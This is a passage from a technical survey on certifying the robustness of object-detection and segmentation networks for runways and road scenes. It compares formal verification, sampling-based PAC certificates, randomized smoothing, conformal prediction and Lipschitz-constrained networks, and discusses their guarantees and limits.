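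The brightness shifts here are more than ten times those that Cohen and colleagues could handle, and the detectors have a much more realistic structure. A likely reason is that brightness, contrast and blur each depend on one number, which makes branch and bound much easier. For the SSD at a shift of 0.1, the verifier needed about 40 cases per image. Independent pixel noise depends on 49,152 numbers. Brückner and colleagues report no results for it, so their proofs don't cover an attacker who can alter individual pixels.

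The improved IoU bounds made only a small difference. Brückner and colleagues also ran their tool with the bounds of Cohen and colleagues. On the SSD at a brightness shift of 0.02, the new bounds were over 50% tighter, but the verifier examined 370 cases instead of 378, and the average time fell from 114.5 to 114.1 seconds. Brückner's team concludes that verification works well with either method. The new bounds should matter more when a verifier has no time to split the problem.

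Replacing max pooling with average pooling made a much bigger difference. Detectors usually shrink their intermediate images by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Average pooling is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. Brückner and colleagues trained the smaller YOLOv3 both ways. At a brightness shift of 0.3, they proved all 50 images robust with average pooling, in 56 seconds each. With max pooling they proved 15, found 2 violations and ran out of time on 33, despite a limit of 30 minutes per image. Mean average precision was barely lower with average pooling, at 86.6% compared with 86.9%. Engineers who want a verifiable detector should try average pooling first, but they would have to retrain an existing detector to use it, and the loss of accuracy may be larger on street scenes.

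IoUCert still proved 28 of 50 images robust for the smaller YOLOv3 at a brightness shift of 1.0, the full range of pixel values. If the program cut off values below black, a shift that large could turn the whole image black, and no detector could find a runway in it. The brightness model therefore probably lets values go beyond black and white, which preserves the picture. A real camera loses detail when an image is overexposed or underexposed, so these proofs don't cover severe exposure errors.

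IoUCert also simplifies NMS by assuming that the detector outputs only its highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality when the image contains one object, because NMS never removes the top box. That is true of the top box, but their own definition of a correct detection also requires the output to contain exactly one box. If a second box survives elsewhere in the image, it is a false detection, and a check on the top box can still succeed. A car could then brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist.

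The simplification fails when there are several objects, because the top box may belong to a lorry and prove nothing about the pedestrian beside it. Brückner and colleagues leave multiple objects and the full NMS step to future work. They also exclude newer YOLO versions, which use attention or predict boxes without anchors. Verifying NMS itself, or a full-size YOLO model, requires other methods.

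### The detectors in the verification competition

The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's YOLO benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The team trained the network on deliberately perturbed images. The input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, so the overview table in the 2025 report must be wrong to list at most 308 inputs for this benchmark.

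The property requires that, for every allowed change in the image, at least one box in the network's raw output still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. This is weaker than box stability because a different box may satisfy the property as the image changes, and additional false boxes are allowed. Brückner and colleagues criticise the competition's detector problems for checking particular boxes and classes without testing the whole detector. In their own experiments, they used the same network but added a requirement on the IoU.

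α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both attempted this benchmark in 2025. In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN lost only 56 of 2,400 points across 24 benchmarks, so it must have scored at least 44 of the 100 points available for YOLO. That score is relative to the best tool and doesn't reveal how many detections α,β-CROWN proved robust. The IoUCert results are therefore more informative about this network.

The competition's largest image input belongs to a benchmark named after Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier. The network has a modest 1.8 million parameters but about 1.2 million inputs, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. It combines max pooling with leaky ReLUs. In 2025 the organisers hadn't yet obtained a description of the benchmark, so the competition report doesn't state what the property requires.

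### Runways and roads

Cohen, Elboher, Brückner and their colleagues verified nine detectors in total, not counting the max-pooling variant. Five find runways, two find handwritten digits, one finds objects in everyday photographs, and one finds traffic signs. None was tested on street scenes recorded from a car, so there is no proof of this kind for a detector of pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles on the road.

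Runways suit the current methods because an image taken on approach usually shows only one runway, whereas a street scene usually contains many road users. Aircraft makers also have a regulatory reason to take part, since the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects verification to help show that a neural network meets its requirements.

Two further aviation studies verify classifiers, although they sound like work on detectors. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined what they call an object detection system from Boeing. It classifies an image of 255 by 255 pixels as "vehicle" or "person", or reports a novel object if neither score is high enough, but it doesn't output a box. They used Venus on 20 images, with a two-hour limit for each. At a noise level of 10⁻⁴, they proved all 20 robust, in about 40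 minutes each. At 10⁻³, they proved 6, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 10⁻², they found 10 counterexamples and proved none.

In one of these counterexamples, a vehicle was misclassified as a novel object. An aircraft or a car could respond cautiously to that mistake because its system would still have detected an object, but it would get no such warning if the detector lost the object's box.

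The other study, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), examined an Airbus prototype that classifies small cropped images as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and was more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The study introduced a time-saving method that would work for detectors. If a network is robust to a brightness shift of 0.3, it is also robust to 0.2, and if it fails at 0.3, it also fails at 0.4. When noise and brightness vary together, a staircase-shaped line separates the pairs of values that pass from those that fail, and the program only has to follow it. This settled 59% of the problems without running the verifier.

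Luo, Ma and Han (2023) pointed out in *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild* that hardly any verification benchmarks dealt with driving, and even fewer with detection or segmentation, so they proposed some for both tasks. For detection, they suggested disturbing only a patch of the image, which they considered more realistic than noise across the whole image. A patch can represent a sticker on a sign or dirt on part of the lens. It also limits the number of free inputs. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 300 colour values, but if its content is fixed and only its position varies, two numbers describe it. The two free inputs in the competition's CCTSDB benchmark may be the position of such a patch.

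## Guarantees for full-size detectors from sampling, smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

A full-size YOLO detector takes a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million values. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate that even basic bound propagation on such a network may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, about ten times what their server had. They presumably mean linear bounds, because plain intervals need only two numbers per neuron. By their count, the network proposes 25,200 boxes. If each box has four coordinates, a confidence score and 80 class scores, there are 2.1 million outputs. Storing a linear bound for each output, with one weight per input value, would take about 10,000 GB. Processing the outputs in batches would save memory but take longer, and the bounds for such a deep network would probably be too loose anyway.

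Researchers who want a guarantee at this scale have therefore changed either what they guarantee or the detector itself. Some estimate how often random noise makes an existing detector fail, or use labelled images to correct its output. Others modify the detector to limit how quickly its output can change as the input changes.

### Enclosing the outputs by sampling

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leave the detector unchanged and ask whether an object could disappear from its output. They want to show, with confidence at least 1 − β, that

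P( the output after NMS contains a box with the right class and an IoU of at least τ ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability refers to images drawn at random from the perturbation set, and β is the chance that a sample leads to a false claim. Researchers call such a statement probably approximately correct (PAC).

The method starts by enclosing the network's raw outputs, before NMS, in a region Z. The program runs the detector on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and records the largest deviation vⱼ of each output j from its original value. Other copies could produce larger deviations, so the program draws 5,000 fresh ones and finds the smallest factor c that covers them all:

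Z = { y : |yⱼ − F(x₀)ⱼ| ≤ c·vⱼ for every output j }

Suppose a box's left edge moved by up to 3 pixels in the 30,000 copies and by up to 3.3 in the fresh ones, and no other output exceeded its earlier maximum by more than 10%. Then c is 1.1, and the program widens every range by 10%.

The guarantee for Z comes from the scenario approach, a method from control engineering. An engineer fits d numbers to randomly drawn constraints, and a theorem gives the number of draws after which a new random constraint will hold with probability at least 1 − α:

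N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2d + 2d ln(2/α)/α

Fitting one limit for each of the 25,200 boxes, with α and β at 2%, would take about 11.7 million samples. Liu and colleagues fit only c, so d is 1. With α and β set to 0.0099, they need about 2,007 samples, and they use 5,000 fresh copies.

### Verifying NMS over the whole region

The next step checks whether NMS could lose the object for any output in Z. It looks for a "safe" box that, throughout Z, has the right class, a confidence above the detector's threshold and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. There must also be no point in Z where a badly placed box of the same class, meaning one whose IoU with the true box is below τ, scores at least as high as the safe box and overlaps it enough to suppress it.

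If there is at least one safe box, the object can't disappear. Either the safe box survives NMS, or a higher-scoring box replaces it, and the replacement must also fit the object well.

For example, suppose box A around a pedestrian always fits well and has a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. Box B overlaps it heavily, has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7, and may have an IoU of only 0.4 with the true box. Both could score 0.65, and B might then remove A and leave a poor box, so A isn't safe. A would be safe if B's confidence never rose above 0.55.

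The commercial optimiser Gurobi computes the limits on the overlaps, using the same division-free form of the IoU condition as Elboher and colleagues. The program first discards the boxes that can't affect the object, which are most of the 25,200, so this step takes 4.9 seconds per object on average. The step involves no sampling and is sound for every output in Z. Unlike IoUCert, it also works when an image contains several objects.

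### Refining the region, and adding up the errors

If the check fails, the optimiser returns an output y in Z for which the object disappears. The network may never produce y, because Z allows each output value to vary independently. The program therefore estimates the distance from y to the nearest output the network can produce, and removes a ball of that radius around y from Z.

The nearest sampled output would give too large a radius, since the network may produce outputs closer to y than any in the sample. Liu and colleagues correct for this with a constant C, which they estimate from the distances between sampled outputs. If the sampled outputs lie between B and A from y, the radius is

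(B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C), or zero if this is negative

With B = 20, A = 22 and C = 2, the program removes a ball of radius 3.2, although the nearest sample is 20 away. It then checks NMS again.

Estimating the radius takes 2,000 new samples and estimating C reuses earlier ones, so the total is 30,000 + 5,000 + 2,000 = 37,000 samples. The region Z may miss 0.99% of the perturbed images, and the ball may remove another 0.99%, which leaves at least 98.02% covered. The chance of an unlucky sample is 0.99% for Z and just under 1% for the refinement, so the confidence is also 98%. Each further round would lower coverage and confidence by about one percentage point each, and Liu and colleagues stop after one round.

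For a single object and a fixed IoU threshold, a simpler test gives the same guarantee. If the detector loses the object in more than 2% of perturbed images, the chance that it finds the object in all of 194 random ones is below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. An engineer could therefore run the detector on 194 random perturbed images and, if it never loses the object, claim with 98% confidence that it finds the object in at least 98% of perturbed images. Liu and colleagues compare their 37,000 samples with the 11 million needed to bound all the boxes at once, but the claim about one object doesn't require bounding all the boxes. Their method is stricter than the 194 runs because a certified object remains detected for every output in Z, including combinations that no sample produced, although the 98% figure doesn't reflect this.

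### Results on eight YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The images contain 527 objects. Every colour value could change independently by up to one or two brightness levels, with all changes equally likely. Average running times ranged from 43 to 147 seconds on a server with eight graphics processors.

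They then checked each verdict on a million random perturbations. Between 98.6% and 100% of the certified objects passed, depending on the model and noise level. For YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, the published rates imply that the method certified 374 of the 527 objects at one brightness level, and that 4 of those failed the check. Those failures are consistent with the guarantee, which allows the detector to lose an object in up to 20,000 of the million perturbed copies.

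At two noise levels, the method certified about 325 objects for the same model. Doubling the noise raised the number of objects that failed the million-copy check only from 137 to 148, so the detector probably misses or badly misplaces most of the uncertified objects even without noise.

The check on a million random copies is stronger evidence than the certificate it was meant to evaluate. If the detector finds an object in all million copies, its miss rate for that object on such copies is below four in a million, with 98% confidence.

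The group also took 40 images from the sensors of its own autonomous vehicles and labelled them by hand. With noise of a third and two thirds of a brightness level, every object certified for YOLO11x passed the check, and the method took 32 seconds on average. Unlike the deterministic proofs for runway detectors, this test used a full-size detector and images from a vehicle's sensors. The published results don't include the share of objects that received a certificate, so the method may have certified few objects despite the high pass rate.

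The NMS check can also cover detections of objects that aren't there. On 10 COCO images with three kinds of noise, the method certified between 86% and 92% of the detections that stayed correct under a million random perturbations, and none of its certificates was wrong. These percentages may be based on very few detections, since the figure for two of the noise types, 92.31%, equals 12/13.

### Random noise is much weaker than an attacker

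An attacker chooses the perturbation instead of drawing it at random. Liu and colleagues simulated such an attack with projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. At τ = 0.5, their certified lower bounds on the IoU differed from the attack results by 0.42 to 0.53 on average.

These are absolute differences, so they don't directly show whether the bounds lie above or below the attack results. The bound from plain sampling depends only on the overlaps seen in a million random copies. The bound from Z must also allow for outputs that no sample produced, so it should be lower. It is also closer to the attack results for every model and noise level, and Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for individual objects with YOLO11x. The attack results must therefore mostly lie below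 both bounds.

An attacker can thus push the overlap well below the certified "lower bound" while staying within the same perturbation set. With a gap of 0.5, a detection with a certified IoU of 0.8 might drop to 0.3 under attack, and the car would lose the object. A deterministic lower bound could never exceed the overlap under attack. Liu and colleagues treat closeness to the attack result as a sign of tighter bounds, but for random noise the higher bound is tighter, as long as it holds.

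A calculation shows why sampling misses such attacks. Suppose a score is the sum of all 1,228,800 colour values, and each value can change by up to ε. An attacker who lowers every value by ε lowers the score by 1,228,800 ε. Independent uniform noise mostly cancels out, so the score's standard deviation is only 640 ε. The attack is 1,920 standard deviations from the average, and no realistic number of samples would come near it.

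Liu and colleagues argue that a network that withstands common disturbances such as sensor noise with high probability is acceptable in practice, and that demanding complete robustness often makes networks much less accurate. This is reasonable for sensor noise only if the assumed distribution matches the camera's noise. Real noise depends on brightness, and image compression makes neighbouring pixels vary together. The theorem holds for any distribution that can be sampled independently, so an engineer could use recorded noise or random fog strengths instead, but the guarantee would apply only to the distribution sampled.

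At 12 frames a second, a permitted failure rate of 2% means that the detector could lose an object about once every four seconds. A tracker can bridge such gaps if they are isolated. Reducing the rate to one in a million would require about 37 million fresh copies to fit c, at 98% confidence for that step.

### Is the method unsound?

Brückner and colleagues write that the probabilistic verifier in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* scales to larger networks but gives unsound robustness certificates, even for small models. The certificates are unsound by the usual definition, because the verifier can return "safe" even when the perturbation set contains an image in which the detector misses the object.

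Liu and colleagues state that PAC methods can't give deterministic guarantees. Their theorem limits the share of random images in which the object disappears, so a certificate is wrong only if the object disappears more often than that limit allows. None of their experiments shows this.

The remark about small models is harder to defend. Liu and colleagues also describe a deterministic way to compute the distance to the nearest possible output for small networks. They report using sound verification instead of sampling on a six-layer runway network from Cohen and colleagues. Brückner and colleagues give no example of a false certificate for a small network. They may mean only that the sampling version is probabilistic even for small networks.

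The method returns "unsafe" if it still can't prove the property after the last refinement, so the verdict often means only "unknown". It gave this verdict to between 3% and 15% of the objects that survived a million perturbations.

### Smoothing the detector

Randomized smoothing does cover attackers, but it replaces the network with a different one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) defines the smoothed classifier as the one that returns the label F gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

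H(x) = the label y that maximises P( F(x + noise) = y )

A small shift of the image changes the set of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of votes for each label can't change quickly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each colour value, a label with vote share p keeps at least the share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

after any change of Euclidean length r. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 0.9 and r equals σ, at least 61% of the votes remain, and the label still wins. The guarantee covers every change of that length, including the worst, apart from a small chance of error because the program estimates p from samples.

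In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) extended this to object detectors and described their work as the first certified defence for them. Averaging the coordinates of noisy detections doesn't work well, because a few extreme values can shift an average a long way. For example, if a box edge has an average position of 320 in an image 640 pixels wide, and r/σ is 1.44, as in their experiments, the theory guarantees only that the edge stays between 48 and 592.

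Median smoothing uses the median of the noisy results instead. After a change of length r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy results, here the 7.5th and the 92.5th. If those percentiles are at 315 and 325, the median position of the edge stays between them wherever the outliers are.

For each image, the program makes 2,000 noisy copies, partly removes the noise with a separate denoising network, and runs the whole detector, including NMS, on each copy. To match boxes across runs, it groups them by label and by their position in a 3 by 3 grid, then sorts each group by location. It then takes the median of each coordinate. To find the lowest possible IoU, it checks the same 16 extreme boxes that Cohen and colleagues later used.

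Chiang and colleagues tested three detectors on 5,000 COCO images, for image changes with a Euclidean length below 0.36. The scores are average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections. Certified precision is the score guaranteed under any such change.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
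| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing thus reduced YOLOv3's precision by a third, and the guarantee covers little of the remaining precision. A change of length 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 by 640 image, alters each color value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, although an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

The true robustness may be much better than the certified figure. An attack reduced the smoothed detector's recall, the share of objects it finds, by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. But the drop may also have been small because the attack was weak, since it estimated the direction of each step from only five noisy copies.

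The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so the vehicle has to run that version on the road. With 2,000 runs per image, six cameras and 12 images a second, it would need 144,000 detector runs a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification for classifiers by calculating how noise affects a local linear approximation of the network. A similar speed-up for detectors would still leave far too many runs.

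Liu and colleagues report that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples at one of their noise levels. That figure assumes a certified radius six times the standard deviation of the noise, whereas Chiang and colleagues used a ratio of 1.44. More noise would reduce the number of samples but also lower accuracy. On 50 COCO images with YOLO11x, the bounds from the two methods were about equally close to the attack results, with average differences of 0.42 and 0.44 at the lower noise level.

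### Calibrating the boxes

Conformal prediction corrects a detector's output using labelled images that the detector hasn't trained on, and it doesn't use a perturbation set. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) adjusts three settings: the confidence below which the detector drops a box, the margin around each remaining box, and the number of class labels reported per box.

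Suppose an engineer wants the enlarged boxes to contain every true box in at least 90% of images, and has 99 labelled images for calibration. The rule is to choose the smallest margin for which

(number of images with an uncovered box + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.1

This allows 9 failures, so if 9 images need a margin above 14 pixels and the others need at most 14, the margin is 14. The guarantee holds because a new image is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 by the margin they need, so it has a 10% chance of being among the 10 that need the most.

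The settings depend on each other, because a detector can't put a margin around a box it has dropped. Andéol and colleagues therefore set the confidence threshold before the margin and the labels, and prove that the guarantees for the margin and the labels still hold. For example, an engineer who wants a total error rate of 10% can allow 5% for position and 5% for class.

The detector's parameters stay the same, and the guarantee applies to its corrected output. The guarantee concerns how the boxes compare with the true labels on new images, so a stable wrong answer counts as an error. The method works for any detector and adds very little computation.

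However, the 90% is an average over possible test images and calibration sets, so the guarantee can still hold if 5% of images come from night driving and the method fails on all of them. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. They also assume that calibration and test images are independent and come from the same distribution. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, and a margin calibrated in summer may be too small in snow.

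A box that is large enough always contains the pedestrian, so the size of the margin matters as much as the percentage. Wide margins on a narrow street could make the planner treat free space as occupied. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more true objects but also more false ones.

A guarantee's meaning also depends on whether the unit counted is an image or an object. Andéol and colleagues mainly count images, whereas *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) counts objects. It tests a small YOLO11 model on COCO with a permitted error rate of 10%. Counting objects gives a crowded crossing more weight than an empty road.

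### Building a detector that changes slowly

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. A network g has the constant L if

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖ for every image x and every change δ

For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid constant L for the whole network. If no layer can enlarge a change, the network can't either, and L is 1. Suppose such a classifier scores "pedestrian" 2 points above every other class. A change of length r can reduce that lead by at most √2·r, so the label cannot change for any r below 1.41. This certificate is deterministic, holds even for changes chosen by an attacker, and takes only one run of the network. Ordinary networks usually have a very large L, so engineers have to build the limit into the network before training.

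*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applies Lipschitz limits to most of an SSD detector. It constrains the convolutions so that they can't enlarge a change in their input, and replaces most of the activation and pooling functions with ones suited to such networks. The part that predicts classes also has a Lipschitz limit, but the part that predicts box coordinates doesn't, because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks can handle such regression tasks. NMS is unchanged.

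LipSSD was tested on KITTI, a driving dataset with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and on images of runways and everyday photographs. The table gives mean average precision without an attack and under an attack aimed at the box coordinates. The attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1 for KITTI and the runways, and 3 for the photographs.

| Dataset | SSD, no attack | LipSSD, no attack | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
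|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 79.8% | 76.8% | 27.5% | 70.4% |
| LARD (runways) | 95.1% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 20.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | 78.7% | 56.6% | 2.6% | 33.2% |

On KITTI, LipSSD's precision was 3 points lower than the ordinary SSD's without an attack, but it kept most of that precision under attack. With a perturbation of length 3, it reached 48.9%, compared with 7.0% for the ordinary SSD. Training took about twice as long, but the finished network runs as fast as a standard one. The large loss on everyday photographs suggests the method may perform poorly on more varied scenes. Lébé and colleagues also trained a less strictly limited version, which reached 65.1% on those photographs but was less robust.

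These figures are not guarantees, because a stronger attack could lower them. Lébé and colleagues write that researchers have certified Lipschitz networks for classification and segmentation, but not yet for object detection. Certifying detection still requires a bound on the box coordinates and a way to handle NMS. The NMS check of Liu and colleagues might handle NMS, since it is sound for any region that contains all the outputs. If a Lipschitz bound, rather than random samples, defined that region, the whole certificate would be deterministic and would apply to the specially built network.

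### Whether this is formal verification

Researchers use the term "formal" differently. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* counts smoothing among the methods with formal guarantees. Blohm, Indri and colleagues write in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that sampling-based approaches don't provide formal guarantees. They propose a probabilistic version of robustness that combines sampling with a robustness check at each sampled point. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), on segmentation networks, offers only "strong probabilistic assurances" where deterministic methods take too much computation. Liu and colleagues list PAC verification as a separate category from formal verification.

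| Method | What carries the guarantee | Does it cover attackers? | Does it depend on random samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with an NMS check | The original detector | No | Yes |
| Median smoothing | The smoothed detector | Yes, up to a stated size | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | The corrected boxes and labels | No | Yes |
| Lipschitz limits | A specially built network | Yes, but no detector has a certificate yet | No |

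If formal verification means proving a property for every input in a set, only a Lipschitz certificate would fully qualify. Median smoothing comes close because its theorem covers every change up to the stated size, and only the percentiles are estimated. Chiang and colleagues set the confidence of each estimate at 99.999%. Liu and colleagues' method includes a formal proof about NMS, but its conclusion about images is statistical. Conformal prediction is a form of testing with a proven error rate.

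Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. For example, a carmaker could take "certified" to mean that no attacker can remove a pedestrian's bounding box, when the certificate only limits how often random noise removes it.

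## Segmentation, lidar and sensor-fusion networks

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so verifying the network resembles verifying hundreds of thousands of classifiers on the same image. Street images in CamVid, a public driving dataset, measure 720 by 960 pixels, so a network that distinguishes 12 classes computes 8.3 million scores for each image. Researchers cannot expect to prove that all 691,200 labels stay fixed, because some pixels always lie on the edge between two objects, where the scores nearly tie and a tiny change flips the label. They therefore measure how many pixels keep their labels.

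### The share of pixels proved robust

Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark* (2023), use a measure called the robustness value:

robustness value = 100% × (pixels proved robust) / (all pixels)

A verifier checks whether a pixel is robust by computing the range of every class score at that pixel over the perturbation set. If "road" scores between 4 and 6 and no other class can exceed 3, the pixel is robust. If "pavement" can reach 4.5, the ranges overlap and the pixel's status is unknown. A pixel is non-robust if a label other than the original is certain to have the highest score.

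A high robustness value is weak evidence about small objects. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall fills at most 4,000 of the 1.44 million pixels in a nuScenes frame, or 0.28%. The robustness value could be 99% even if an attacker could erase the pedestrian. Pal and colleagues also compute a robust IoU, which averages the overlap for each class across all classes, so pedestrians count as much as road surface. Their third measure, robustness sensitivity, divides the number of labels not proved robust by the number of pixels attacked. If an attack on 50 pixels leaves 200 labels unproved, the sensitivity is 4.

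### Star sets and toy images

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended the NNV tool's star-set method from classifiers to segmentation. A star set for images has a central image and a group of change images, each representing a possible change to the central one. Convolution, average pooling and the up-sampling layers that restore the image to its full size are all linear, so NNV can compute their effect exactly by applying them to the central image and each change image.

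To enclose a ReLU tightly, however, NNV must solve two optimisation problems to find the exact range of the ReLU's input. Estimating the range is faster but gives a looser bound. Tran and colleagues let the user choose how many ReLUs get the estimate, which is the "relaxed reachability" of their title. Verivital's *Semantic Segmentation*, an example in NNV's documentation, sets this relaxation halfway between precise and fast and allows each pixel to change by about 1.3 brightness levels.

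The images in that example measure 64 by 84 pixels and come from M2NIST, a dataset whose images each contain up to three handwritten digits. Pal and colleagues proposed benchmark networks for M2NIST and for images of single digits. They acknowledge that clearly separated digits are much easier to segment than images from a vehicle.

The carmaker Changan supplied a benchmark that uses photographs of cars. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes its networks as two simplified versions of U-Net, a common segmentation design, with 275,000 to 373,000 neurons. The images measure 31 by 47 pixels and come from a collection with 16 pictures of each of 318 cars, so they aren't street scenes. Changan's engineers made each network output a single number, the count of pixels that match a reference mask, so that an ordinary verifier can check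 the property. The count must stay above 1,314 out of 1,457 when every colour value may change by one or three brightness levels. Up to 142 labels may therefore be wrong, and they could all lie in one patch of about 12 by 12 pixels.

α,β-CROWN proved 39 of these properties a year later and found no counterexamples, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). It was the only tool with results on this benchmark, which didn't count towards the scores.

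### Sampling for full-size networks

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, several of whom also develop NNV, gave up deterministic proofs to handle full-size networks. They instead looked for a region that contains the network's scores for nearly all randomly perturbed copies of an image.

The program first runs the network on about 4,000 random copies. It compresses the millions of scores to a few main directions of variation and takes the smallest convex region around the results. The scores for a new copy may fall outside this region, so the program adds a "clipping block", which moves them to the nearest point inside. The program then only has to bound the error that compression and clipping introduce.

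The program measures this error on 8,000 fresh copies. For each copy, it scales the error in every score and keeps the largest result. It uses the second largest of these 8,000 values as its limit. If more than 0.1% of all perturbed copies exceeded this limit, there would be only a 0.3% chance of drawing 8,000 copies with at most one above it. The group can therefore claim with 99.7% confidence that the region, once widened by this limit, contains the scores for at least 99.9% of perturbed copies.

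Keeping one number per copy lets the guarantee cover all pixels at once. With a separate guarantee for each score, the chances of failure would have to be added together. For 8.3 million scores, even a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each would add up to more than 1, making the combined guarantee meaningless.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Image size | Copies covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
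| Lung X-rays (medical) | U-Net | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500, retinal scans (medical) | U-Net | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 1024 × 2048 | 99% | 3.5 min |

For Cityscapes, the group used a simpler version without the clipping block and only 921 copies.

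Hashemi and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN and NNV on the first three networks, but both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of main memory and 48 GB of GPU memory. A rough calculation for star sets shows why. One of the CamVid tests turns 41,472 bright pixels black or nearly black, and each pixel's three colour values can vary independently. A star set needs a separate image for each value that can vary, or 124,416 images in total. Storing them all as full arrays of 720 by 960 by 3 four-byte numbers takes about 1,000 GB, before the network has processed anything. Deterministic proofs may still be possible for these networks when only a few numbers can vary, as with brightness or fog.

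The sampled guarantee is also conservative. When the group ran a million perturbed copies of one CamVid image through the network, about three produced scores outside the guaranteed ranges, while the guarantee allows up to a thousand. The observed ranges were 53% as wide as the guaranteed ones.

On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with two randomized-smoothing methods. At the largest perturbation, a Euclidean distance of 0.82, the smoothing methods left 39% and 28% of pixels without a guarantee, compared with 0.08% for the new method. But smoothing covers the worst image within that distance, whereas the new method covers random ones. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a random change of that size alters a typical value by less than a tenth of a brightness level, so it is unsurprising that almost every label stays the same. The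 group acknowledges that the two guarantees differ and suggests extending its own to the worst distribution in future work.

### A deterministic certificate for street scenes

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) obtained deterministic robustness guarantees on Cityscapes by adapting DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network, to have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. A change of norm ε in the image then produces a combined change of at most L·ε in the scores of all pixels.

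Because the limit applies to all pixels together, an attacker has to divide a fixed budget among them. If the correct label leads at a pixel by m points, flipping it uses up at least

r = m / (√2 · L)

and an attack of length ε can flip a group of pixels only if

r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² ≤ ε²

Suppose L is 1 and every pixel has a lead of 0.0141, so r is 0.01. An attack of length 0.1 can then flip at most 100 pixels, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1². For a real image, the program sorts the pixels by r and adds up the squares, starting with the smallest, for as long as the total stays within the square of the attack's length. Pixels that the network already mislabels have r = 0 and count as lost from the start, so stable errors don't improve the result.

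The table compares this certificate with SegCertify, a smoothing method that runs an ordinary DeepLabV3 on many noisy copies of each image. Both used 1024 by 1024 pixel images.

| Largest change (Euclidean) | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz limit | 81.80% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
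| 0.17 | Lipschitz limit | 77.34% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

SegCertify's figures dropped to 53% and 39% with 60 runs instead of 80 or 120. The Lipschitz network took a tenth of a second per image, which is almost fast enough for one nuScenes camera, but Massena and colleagues timed it on a data-centre graphics processor.

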